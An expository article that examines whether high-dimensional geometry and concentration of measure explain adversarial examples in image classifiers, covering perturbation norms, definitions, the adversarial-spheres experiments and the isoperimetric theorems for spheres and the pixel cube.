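# Does High-Dimensional Geometry Alone Explain Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers?

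## What would it mean for geometry alone to explain adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the network's labels match the labels that people gave to a large collection of example images. Good networks make few mistakes on new images of the same kind. But in 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. showed that one can often take an image that a network labels correctly and compute a change, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

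Researchers still do not agree on what explains adversarial examples. Some explanations attribute them to the number of dimensions. An image made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any region that is not tiny. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a region, almost every image lies close to a mistake, whatever the design of the network. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a hypothesis, and a series of theorems followed. Whether the theorems explain failures on real photographs depends on what "close" and "wrong" mean and on which classifiers each theorem covers.

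### How small is a small perturbation?

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. When these numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each photograph is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x and obtains x′ = x + δ. The size of δ is usually limited in one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit may alter every pixel value slightly. The radius ε is the largest perturbation allowed in the chosen norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 defended classifiers at the usual radii, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2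 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps on that scale.

An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is the longest the ℓ∞ limit allows. Two points drawn uniformly at random from the cube are typically about 22.6 apart, because the squared difference between two random numbers in [0, 1] averages 1/6 and √(3072/6) ≈ 22.6. Opposite corners are √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart. So the ℓ∞ attack moves an image by less than 8% of the typical distance between two random points, and the ℓ2 attack by about 2%. These percentages are for points spread evenly through the cube, and photographs are not spread that way.

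A norm also doesn't measure visibility very well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the norm limit as a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker can do, rather than as a theory of what people find similar. The limit is useful because it lets everyone attack and defend under the same rules.

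Under those rules, the standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a strong, standardised attack within the radius. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The most robust one was produced by adversarial training, which adds adversarial perturbations to the training images. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, so about a quarter of the images still fail after years of work on defences. The true robust accuracy could be lower, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist.

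### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to an input x, and c(x) is the true label, for instance the one a careful person would choose. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in use. They differ in which label they compare with f(x′), the classifier's label for the perturbed input x′.

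- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The perturbation changes the classifier's label, whether or not the old label was right.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The perturbed input lands in the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier no longer returns the true label of the original image.

The definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, because f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then all the same. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) consider both conditions close enough to true, for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, that the choice of definition seldom matters in practice. Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition because a test set has labels only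 for the original photographs.

Even at the usual radius of 8/255, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions do not fully agree. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own adversarially trained network at that radius and, in a small study, had people label the resulting images. People gave the original label about 90% of the time. The other 10% or so came from images that no longer fit that label. A classifier that labels such an image as people now would is wrong under the corrupted-instance definition but right under the error-region definition.

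For data other than images, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of random bits. Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when two particular bits are both 1, while the learned rule requires those two bits and 28 others to be 1. To change the learned rule's usual "no" to a "yes", an attacker has to set all 30 bits to 1, which takes 15 flips on average. Causing an error never takes more than three. Setting the two relevant bits to 1 makes the true answer "yes", and the learned rule almost always still gives "no". In the rare case where the other 28 bits are already 1, flipping one of them to 0 creates the error. The rule looks robust when measured by prediction changes, even though about three quarters of all inputs are already mistakes or one flip away from one.

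The choice of definition matters most for perfect classifiers. If f and c agree on every input, the error region is empty, so no error-region adversarial example exists at any radius. Under the other two definitions, the same classifier is vulnerable wherever the true label changes within ε of x, because both conditions reduce to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

A classifier might also be perfect in a weaker sense, right on every natural image but wrong on some inputs that never occur naturally, such as photographs with faint computed noise added. Its ordinary error rate would be zero, yet its error region could pass close to every photograph. Arguments that start from a measured test error would not apply to this classifier, because they need that error to be above zero.

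### Expansion and concentration of measure

The geometric argument depends on the ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, which consists of all points within distance ε of A. If A is a classifier's error region, A_ε contains exactly the inputs from which an attacker with radius ε can reach an error. By the error-region definition, the probability of A_ε is therefore the classifier's error rate under attack, so how vulnerable classifiers are becomes a question of how fast the probability of a set grows as ε increases.

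In high dimension they can grow startlingly fast. Take half of a sphere of radius 1 and expand it by 0.1, measured along the surface. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions the expanded set covers (1 + sin 0.1)/2 of the surface, about 55%. For n dimensions Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a lower bound on the covered share:

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

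With ε = 0.1, the points within ε of a half sphere make up more than 99.5% of the sphere in 1,000 dimensions and more than 99.9999% in 3,072. The squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so in 3,072 dimensions a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, and nearly all of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. By an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which sets of a given size expand least), every other set that covers half of the sphere grows at least as much, so half spheres are the worst case for an attacker.

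This behaviour is called concentration of measure. A distribution has it if the ε-expansion of any set of non-negligible probability covers almost everything, even for small ε. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise with a function h(α, ε), the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have when the set itself has probability at least α. In a concentrated space, h stays near 1 for a small ε even when α is as low as 1/100. For the uniform distribution on the sphere, h(0.5, 0.1) is about 0.55 in three dimensions and above 0.999999 in 3,072.

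Concentration depends on the distribution and on how distance is measured, so high dimension alone does not guarantee it. Suppose half of all CIFAR-sized images were entirely black and half entirely white. Each image would still have 3,072 pixel values, but the expansion of the black image would have probability one half until ε reached 55.4, the Euclidean distance between the two images. A classifier that split the cube midway between them would be extremely robust.

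The word "concentrated" is a trap for anyone reading this literature. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, apply it to distributions that put most of their probability in a set of exponentially small volume, and Shafahi and colleagues likewise need class distributions to be "not overly concentrated" for their result to bite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such distributions localized, which avoids the clash. Concentration of measure is what makes adversarial examples unavoidable in the theorems, whereas localization is what may let a classifier escape them. The black and white images are localized and show no concentration of measure. (The two properties are not strict opposites: a distribution squeezed into one tiny ball has both.)

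### Strong, conditional and weak claims

People who say that geometry explains adversarial examples may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave another standing.

The strong claim is that geometry makes every image classifier vulnerable, even one with no errors on natural images. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result of this form for classes whose probability is spread over the cube without very high peaks. The result needs the corrupted-instance definition, because a classifier that is right everywhere cannot be vulnerable under the error-region definition.

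The conditional claim is that geometry makes every classifier with some ordinary test error vulnerable. The error region has probability equal to the test error, so its ε-expansion has probability at least h(test error, ε), which is near 1 in a concentrated space. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved this for concentrated spaces in general. The original hypothesis was also conditional. Gilmer and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry combined with a low but non-zero error rate, and on their artificial dataset of two concentric spheres they trained one network that made no errors and had no adversarial examples. The conditional claim differs greatly from the strong claim in practice, because it means that reducing ordinary error can in principle improve robustness.

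The weak claim, that high dimension contributes to vulnerability together with other causes, is much easier to defend. Zhao's answer to whether geometry explains practical adversarial examples is "likely not by itself", and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suspect that geometry alone is insufficient. But the weak claim is hardly informative without an estimate of how much high dimension contributes.

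Geometry alone can be the explanation only if the strong or the conditional claim holds under the conditions in which classifiers fail, including the size of the perturbation radius ε. Shafahi and colleagues consider it reasonable to let ε grow in proportion to √n, as the diameter of the cube does, and they illustrate their result with an ℓ2 radius of 10. On CIFAR-10 that would be twenty times the customary 0.5, and a guarantee that holds at the larger radius does not explain failures at the smaller one.

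The theorem must also apply to real images. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledged that the bounds proved by 2018, including their own, applied to specific distributions, not the ones that generate images. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left it to future work to determine whether images form a concentrated space.

Finally, the guarantee has to hold for every classifier. If some classifier is robust on those images at that radius, then geometry didn't force the others to fail, and something about the data or the training must be responsible. A partial guarantee would explain only some of the failures. If geometry forced every classifier to fail on one image in twenty, and the best known classifier failed on five in twenty, geometry would account for one of those five.

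Human vision looks like a counterexample to the strong claim. A person's visual system maps images to labels, so it is a classifier too, and Pal and colleagues point out that people keep very good, though imperfect, accuracy on natural images under ℓ2-bounded attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues measured human accuracy of about 90% at 8/255, well above the 75.28% of the best network in Bunzel's survey.

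Human vision is not a decisive counterexample, though, because people may be vulnerable to worse perturbations that no one has found. The attackers in that study optimised their perturbations against a network, and nobody can do the same against a human brain. The conditional claim is even harder to test this way, because people make no errors by definition where human judgement defines the true label. Certified classifiers give firmer evidence, because a mathematical proof shows for each certified image that no perturbation within some radius changes the classifier's label. Pal and colleagues note that such classifiers achieve non-trivial guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which rules out the strong claim for the certified images at the certified radii.

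### The rival explanations

Most of the alternatives share an assumption that the strong claim denies, namely that a more robust classifier is possible.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain adversarial examples by the features that networks use. In their view, perturbations alter non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on natural images but that a small change can reverse. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) contrasts this view with accounts of adversarial examples as mere artifacts.

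Another geometric account starts from the data distribution. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, observe that if natural images occupy only a low-dimensional part of pixel space, many directions lead away from it, and a network can classify the images well but misclassify points just beside them. This account depends on the shape of the data and on what the network learned, not on concentration of measure.

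Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the trained network itself. One suggestion listed by Gilmer and colleagues is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. Another is that their weight matrices have large singular values, which means that layers stretch their inputs strongly in some directions and so amplify small changes.

The last rival explanation is that a robust classifier may well exist but is hard to find through training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites work by Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that robust training can require far more data than ordinary training, and by Bubeck and colleagues, who described cases in which it requires far more computation.

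## Why is almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere close to a rare error?

Gilmer and colleagues tested their hypothesis on artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in n-dimensional space. The paper was first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, after this dataset. Each example is a point drawn uniformly at random from one of the two spheres, which are equally likely to be chosen. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point came from. In most of the experiments, n is 500.

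Unlike with any photograph collection, the experimenters know the distribution exactly and can draw as many fresh examples as they like. Checking whether the length of x is above or below 1.15 always gives the true label, so the task is perfectly solvable. An attack can also stay on the sphere where it started. The true label then never changes, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree.

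### A network with no errors in 20 million tries

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise). Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million points, and it made no errors when they tested it on 20 million new random ones. This result puts the error rate below about 1.5 in ten million with 95% confidence, though the rate may not be zero.

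They then searched for errors with an attack. It starts from a random point that the network labels correctly and takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a numerical score of how wrong its output is. It then moves the point back onto the sphere and repeats these steps until the label is wrong. The attack found errors at a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Two random points on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions are typically about 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. So a typical point was far closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

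When the attack could leave the sphere, it found errors about half as far away. But the errors on the sphere are a bigger problem for theory, because several defences of the time assumed that adversarial examples lie off the set of natural inputs, where a detector could recognise and reject them. An error on the sphere is as probable as any other point there, so a detector of unusual inputs could not distinguish it from the rest.

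The results raise an obvious puzzle. If errors are so close to almost every point, why did 20 million random points all miss them?

### Errors are hardest to reach when they form a cap

Let E be the part of the inner sphere that a classifier mislabels, μ the share of the sphere that E covers, and d(E) the mean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of E. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues gives the largest possible d(E) for a given μ and makes no assumption about the classifier.

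A cap is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut, such as everything north of a given latitude. Among all sets covering the same share of the sphere, a cap has the smallest ε-expansion for every ε. The proof starts from this fact, called the isoperimetric inequality.

One proof, due to Benyamini, uses reflections, and *Stability of the isodiametric problem on the sphere* (2022) describes its basic step. A cut through the centre divides the sphere into a near half and a far half. Wherever the set contains a point in the far half but not its mirror image in the near half, the mirror image replaces the point. The set keeps its size, and its ε-expansion doesn't grow. A cap centred in the near half stays unchanged, while repeating the step with a suitable series of cuts brings any other set closer and closer to a cap.

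The step from expansions to mean distances is short. A random point is farther than t from E exactly when it lies outside the expansion E_t, which happens with probability 1 − μ(E_t). The mean of a distance is the integral of the probability of exceeding each value t, so

d(E) = ∫ (1 − μ(E_t)) dt, taken over all t ≥ 0.

Of all error sets of the same size, a cap makes μ(E_t) as small as possible at every t, and therefore the integral as large as possible. No other error set of that size is farther from a typical point.

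Scattering the errors therefore helps the attacker. In 500 dimensions, the mean distance from a point on the sphere to a single cap covering 1% of it is about 0.10. If the errors are split into two caps of 0.5% at opposite poles, the mean distance falls to about 0.08, because the attacker can move each point toward the closer cap.

### How far away is a cap?

The last step is to calculate the mean distance to a cap, which depends on the dimension. We can center the cap on the pole of the first coordinate, so that it contains every point on the sphere with x₁ above some height t.

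We can draw a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions by drawing n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and dividing each by the length of the vector they form. When n is large, that length is almost always close to √n, so a single coordinate x₁ of the point is nearly normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. For the cap to cover a share μ, a random coordinate has to exceed t with probability μ, which gives t ≈ Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n. A random point has some height x₁, and its shortest route to the cap runs straight towards the pole. Both heights are small in high dimension, so the route has length of about t − x₁. The average of x₁ is zero, which leaves t. For rare errors the result is

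d(E) ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n.

The paper's proof sketch multiplies the length of the route by √2, which loosens the limit without changing how it depends on n. The paper also reports simulations of caps with a million random points, in which the version without the √2 closely matched the measured distances.

The table gives the largest possible mean distance on a sphere of radius 1.

| Error rate μ | Φ⁻¹(1−μ) | n = 500 | n = 3,072 |
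|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface is a small patch around the pole. It begins at height 0.98, and the mean distance to it from a random point on the sphere is about 1.2. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share begins at height 0.10, just above the equator. Nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and therefore close to the cap.

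In the table, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million, a factor of 100,000, only slightly more than doubles the distance. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) notes that, for the same dataset, a classifier needs an error rate exponentially small in n to withstand perturbations of a fixed size as n grows.

The calculation also explains the 20 million missed errors. To reach the cap, a point has to move in one particular direction. A random step of length 0.18 in 500 dimensions typically changes the height by only about 0.008 (0.18/√500), because most of the step goes in other directions. An attacker who follows the network's loss puts the whole step toward the cap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same cap formula for a solid ball of perturbations and uses it to show that when a classifier has to withstand most,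 rather than all, of the perturbations in the ball, the drop in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### How close do trained networks come to the limit?

The theorem sets a maximum on how far a typical point can be from the nearest error, but a network's errors could in principle be much closer. They might form thousands of tiny regions scattered over the sphere, so that most points have one nearby.

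To find out, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs in 500 dimensions: the ReLU network with two layers of 1,000 units, a larger ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and more than 29 million adjustable numbers, and a simple "quadratic" network. They trained each design with five amounts of data, from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. Several times during training, they estimated each network's error rate on the inner sphere from 100,000 random points. They also estimated the mean distance to an error by attacking 100 random points with up to 1,000 small steps each.

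The results were close to the theoretical limit for all three designs. A few networks even appeared slightly better than the limit, which is impossible. The paper attributes this to noise in the estimates and to attacks that missed the closest error. On this dataset, the networks were barely more vulnerable than their error rates required. Even with 29 million parameters, the large network's errors were not noticeably easier to reach than a single cap of the same size.

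The comparison leaves out the most puzzling cases, the networks too accurate for 100,000 random points to reveal any errors. One of these is the network that made no errors in 20 million tries. A cap-shaped error region with this network's mean distance of 0.18 would cover roughly 3 in 100,000 points of the sphere, and 20 million random points would have hit it hundreds of times. With an error rate as low as the test implies, the geometry would have allowed a mean distance of about 0.23 or more. So the theorem explains why this network's errors had to be fairly close, but they were somewhat closer than it required.

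The theorem also can't fully explain the experiments in fewer dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on spheres of fewer than 100 dimensions, their attacks found no errors. This partly fits the formula, because the limit grows as n shrinks. But at n = 100 and an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is still only about 0.5, well within the size of the sphere, and an attack that can move anywhere on the surface has a fair chance of finding errors at that distance. More likely, the low-dimensional networks had learned the task perfectly or almost perfectly, though a failed attack can't prove it. If so, dimension affected whether errors remained as well as how far away they were, and the theorem deals only with distance.

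### A network that is wrong almost everywhere except on the data

The quadratic network is simple enough to show where the remaining errors come from. It has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output multiplies the total of these squares by one number and adds another. With 500 inputs and 1,000 hidden units it has 500,002 adjustable numbers, but its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, has a much shorter description. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, from x to z, the boundary is

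α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1.

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with an axis of half-length 1/√αᵢ in each direction. The network assigns points inside it to the inner sphere and points outside it to the outer one.

The network makes no errors exactly when the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, with every half-axis longer than 1 and shorter than 1.3. Every coefficient αᵢ must therefore lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. A single coefficient above 1 makes the ellipsoid cut into the inner sphere, and a single one below 0.59 makes it extend past the outer sphere.

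With an unlimited supply of training examples, the quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units met this condition in 500 dimensions, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed set of one million examples, most of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range. Yet Głuch and Urbanke give its estimated error rate as about 10⁻²⁰, which is far too low for any random test to measure. At ten billion random points per second, the expected wait for the first mistake would be about 300 years.

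Such accuracy is possible because classifying a random point correctly is a much weaker requirement than classifying every point correctly. A random point spreads its squared length almost evenly over the 500 directions, so the sum on the left of the boundary equation is close to the average coefficient on the inner sphere and close to 1.69 times that average on the outer one. If the average is comfortably between 0.59 and 1, errors in individual coefficients usually cancel, and the point is classified correctly.

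In an extreme case, half of the 500 coefficients are 1.1 and the other half are 0.4. Every coefficient is wrong, but their average is 0.75, so the errors cancel on almost all points and the network mislabels fewer than one in a billion random points on either sphere. On the inner sphere, an attacker can undo the cancellation by moving some of a point's length out of the directions with coefficient 0.4 and into those with coefficient 1.1. Moving a typical point a distance of about 0.4 is enough to reach an error. On the outer sphere, the attacker shifts length the other way, and a distance of about 0.3 is enough.

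Gilmer and colleagues quantified the cancellation for any set of coefficients αᵢ. With m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², the error rate on the inner sphere is approximately 1 − Φ(−m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The approximation comes from the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is nearly normal. It is less reliable far out in the tail, so figures such as 10⁻²⁰ are best read as "too small to measure".

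The same formula shows that a quadratic rule in 2,000 dimensions can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can't be perfect in 2,000 dimensions, because at least 1,000 of its coefficients must be zero, and zero is outside the permitted range. After training, such a network still had estimated error rates of about 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, so ordinary test error gives almost no sign that the rule ignores at least half of the directions.

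### Why does any error remain?

On the spheres, geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable only for classifiers that already make some errors. A perfect classifier exists, can be described in one line, and makes no errors when attacks stay on the spheres' surface. But if a classifier errs on even a small, measurable share of points, almost every point is close to an error. Gilmer and colleagues therefore describe their theorem as reducing the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make a small amount of error.

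We can't answer that second question with the theorem, which takes the error rate μ as given, so the answer must lie in the learning process. The quadratic network's errors came from too little data, since most of its coefficients were wrong after training on a million examples but correct with an unlimited supply. The network in 2,000 dimensions was too small to represent a perfect rule, however much data it received. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also describe the spheres in these experiments as under-sampled, which attributes the errors partly to a lack of data.

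The choice of learning method also matters. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link every pair of data points closer than some threshold, then compute numerical features of each point from the resulting graph. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, a point on each sphere about 1.64, and two points on the outer sphere about 1.84. A threshold between 1.41 and 1.64 therefore links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points with almost no links. A perturbation much smaller than the gap between those distances changes few of the links. Garg and colleagues proved that their method works well on this dataset, where neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers are vulnerable. High dimension helps here because it makes the distances so predictable.

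So the geometry of the spheres lets an attacker reach even a tiny error region from nearly any point, but only if the classifier makes some errors, and a different learner on the same spheres may make none. In practice this offers limited comfort, because improving ordinary accuracy without reaching perfection adds very little distance to the nearest error, and a random test can't distinguish a perfect quadratic network from one with hundreds of wrong coefficients.

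The formula would apply to photographs if they were spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose CIFAR-10 images were spread this way in 3,072 dimensions, with random pairs 22.6 apart, like random points in the cube. The sphere's radius would be about 16. For a classifier with an error rate of 0.5%, like the best ordinary one on that benchmark, the mean distance from an image to the nearest error would then be at most 16 × 2.58/√3072 ≈ 0.74, which is not far from the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

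But the calculation assumes that points are spread evenly over the sphere, and photographs aren't spread evenly. Every direction on the sphere is equivalent, so a cap of errors is equally close to most points wherever it is placed. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so errors at the far end of a direction with large variation may be far from most images. Gilmer and colleagues called the spheres an extremely simple problem, unlikely to capture the full geometry of natural images, and considered it unclear whether anything like their theorem holds for such images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found a possible error set that leaves room for more robustness without reducing test error.

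## Which data distributions do the theorems cover, and which escape them?

The sphere results depend on data being spread evenly over the sphere. Within a year, other researchers had proved similar theorems for cubes, for a broad family of concentrated spaces and for images made by a generator. All of these theorems apply to any classifier, or any classifier with some errors, but they restrict the data in different ways, so a distribution can satisfy one theorem's assumptions and violate another's.

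### Classes spread through the pixel cube

Shafahi and colleagues moved the argument from the sphere to the cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each class has a probability density on the cube, and the theorem depends on only one property of that density, its cap U, which is its largest value relative to the uniform distribution. A class of uniform noise has U = 1, the smallest possible value, and a class confined to a tenth of the cube's volume has a U of at least 10.

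Take any classifier that gives a label to every point of the cube, and any class whose label it gives to at most half of the volume. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or gives a wrong label to some point within ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted in 2026. The condition on volume is mild, because at most one label can fill more than half of the cube. A classifier that labels every image "horse" escapes the theorem for horses but misclassifies every image from the other classes.

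On the sphere, the set that expands least is a cap, but on the cube the best shape depends on the volume and on ε. The proof therefore uses a result about Gaussian space, in which a random point has n independent standard normal coordinates. The set of a given probability that expands least there is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. Applying the normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate turns a random Gaussian point into a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map multiplies every distance by at most that factor. Expanding a set in the cube by ε therefore covers at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding Gaussian set by about 2.5ε.

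The points not labeled "horse" fill at least half of the cube, so their ε-expansion covers at least Φ(2.5ε) of it. The safe horse images are those outside this expansion, in a region with a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If the density of the horse class is at most U, the probability that a horse image is safe is at most U times that bound.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee is about 99.3% in any dimension, because the formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. Dimension matters only because distances within the cube grow with it while the perturbation stays the same size. In three dimensions, a step of length 1 crosses most of the cube, while in 3,072 dimensions two random points are about 22.6 apart. If ten classes divide the cube evenly, each has U = 10 and the guarantee at ε = 1 is still 93%. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, a class with U = 1 gets a guarantee of 85%,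 so even the benchmark radius is large enough for data spread this evenly.

The theorem guarantees nothing until the radius ε reaches about √(ln U/π), where exp(πε²) is as large as U. U can be huge even for classes that look well spread out. Suppose "dark" images have 3,072 pixel values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.9, and "light" images have values drawn between 0.1 and 1. The two ranges mostly overlap, so a single pixel value is weak evidence of the class. But the dark class fills only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is larger than 10¹⁴⁰ and the theorem guarantees nothing below a radius of about 10.

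A robust classifier for these two classes is easy to find. It labels an image dark if its average pixel value is below 0.5. The average of a dark image is almost always close to 0.45, and raising it to 0.5 takes an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8. At radius 2, more than 99.8% of the images in both classes are safe. If a class used the full range of pixel values instead of nine-tenths of it, the theorem implies that at most about three in ten million of its images would be safe at that radius.

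Natural images may lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the cube. Such a surface has no volume, which makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel value before attacking the images. The noise gives the class some volume and makes U finite, but noise of up to 8/255 per value can still leave U as high as 16³⁰⁷². The guarantee would then begin at a radius of about 52, close to the cube's full diagonal of 55.4.

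### Pixel limits, sparse changes and "don't know"

The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, which most benchmarks use. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes no pixel value by more than ε, so the ℓ2 guarantee carries over to the ℓ∞ norm with the same ε. But an ℓ∞ radius of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image, and at 8/255 the formula above gives a negative number. Shafahi and colleagues also derive a sharper version that stays meaningful when the classifier assigns only a small share of the cube to a class. If 1,000 classes divide the cube evenly, as a stand-in for ImageNet, this version guarantees that about 12% of images are vulnerable at 4/255.

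A better proof could not tighten the bound much, because some classifiers nearly match it. Suppose every image in the cube is equally likely, and its class depends only on whether its first pixel value is below 0.5. A classifier that uses only this value can be perfect. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 8/255 can change the prediction only when the value is within 8/255 of 0.5, as it is for about 6% of images in any dimension. An ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.5 can put the whole perturbation into that one value and change the prediction for every image. The geometry of the cube therefore doesn't force widespread ℓ∞ failures at benchmark radii, even on uniformly distributed data.

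Shafahi and colleagues prove that an attacker who may change only k pixel values, but can change them completely, can cause a misclassification with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). If ten classes divide a 3,072-dimensional cube evenly, changing 150 values, about 5% of them, is enough for almost 99% of images.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, the vast majority of which look like static. A classifier with a "don't know" label could reserve its class labels for small regions around real images. This might prevent an attacker from turning a horse into a truck. But the points not labeled "horse" still fill at least half of the cube, so the same proof shows that if the horse class is spread out, a small perturbation can change the label of most horse images to "don't know". Abstaining therefore helps only in uses where a missing answer is better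 than a wrong one.

### Any classifier that makes some errors

The theorem that Mahloujifar and colleagues proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* requires a distribution with concentration of measure and a classifier with some constant error rate, such as 1 in 100. It sets no upper limit on the distribution's density.

The proof uses concentration twice. Here α(b) is the largest share of the distribution that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. If the error region has probability greater than α(b), its b-expansion covers more than half of the distribution. Otherwise, at least half of the distribution would lie farther than b from every error. By concentration, at most a share α(b) of the distribution would lie farther than b from that half. The error region is too large to fit into that share, so some error would lie within b of a point in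 that half, which is a contradiction. Applying concentration again, to the b-expansion, shows that all but a share α(b′) of the distribution lies within b + b′ of an error.

This argument applies to any concentrated space, but the radius depends on how fast α falls. Mahloujifar and colleagues work out the case of normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces, one for each dimension n, where α(b) falls at least as fast as a constant times exp(−kb²/n) when distances are scaled so that a typical input has size n. Examples include the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, the uniform cube, random rotations and random orderings of a list. In these families, a perturbation of order √n can make a classifier with a small error rate fail on almost every input. This holds even if the initial error rate shrinks as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

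Whether a radius of √n is large depends on the size of the inputs. Here inputs have size n, so the radius is a fraction 1/√n of the input, which becomes negligible in high dimension. But in the pixel cube, a radius proportional to √n stays a fixed fraction of the diameter.

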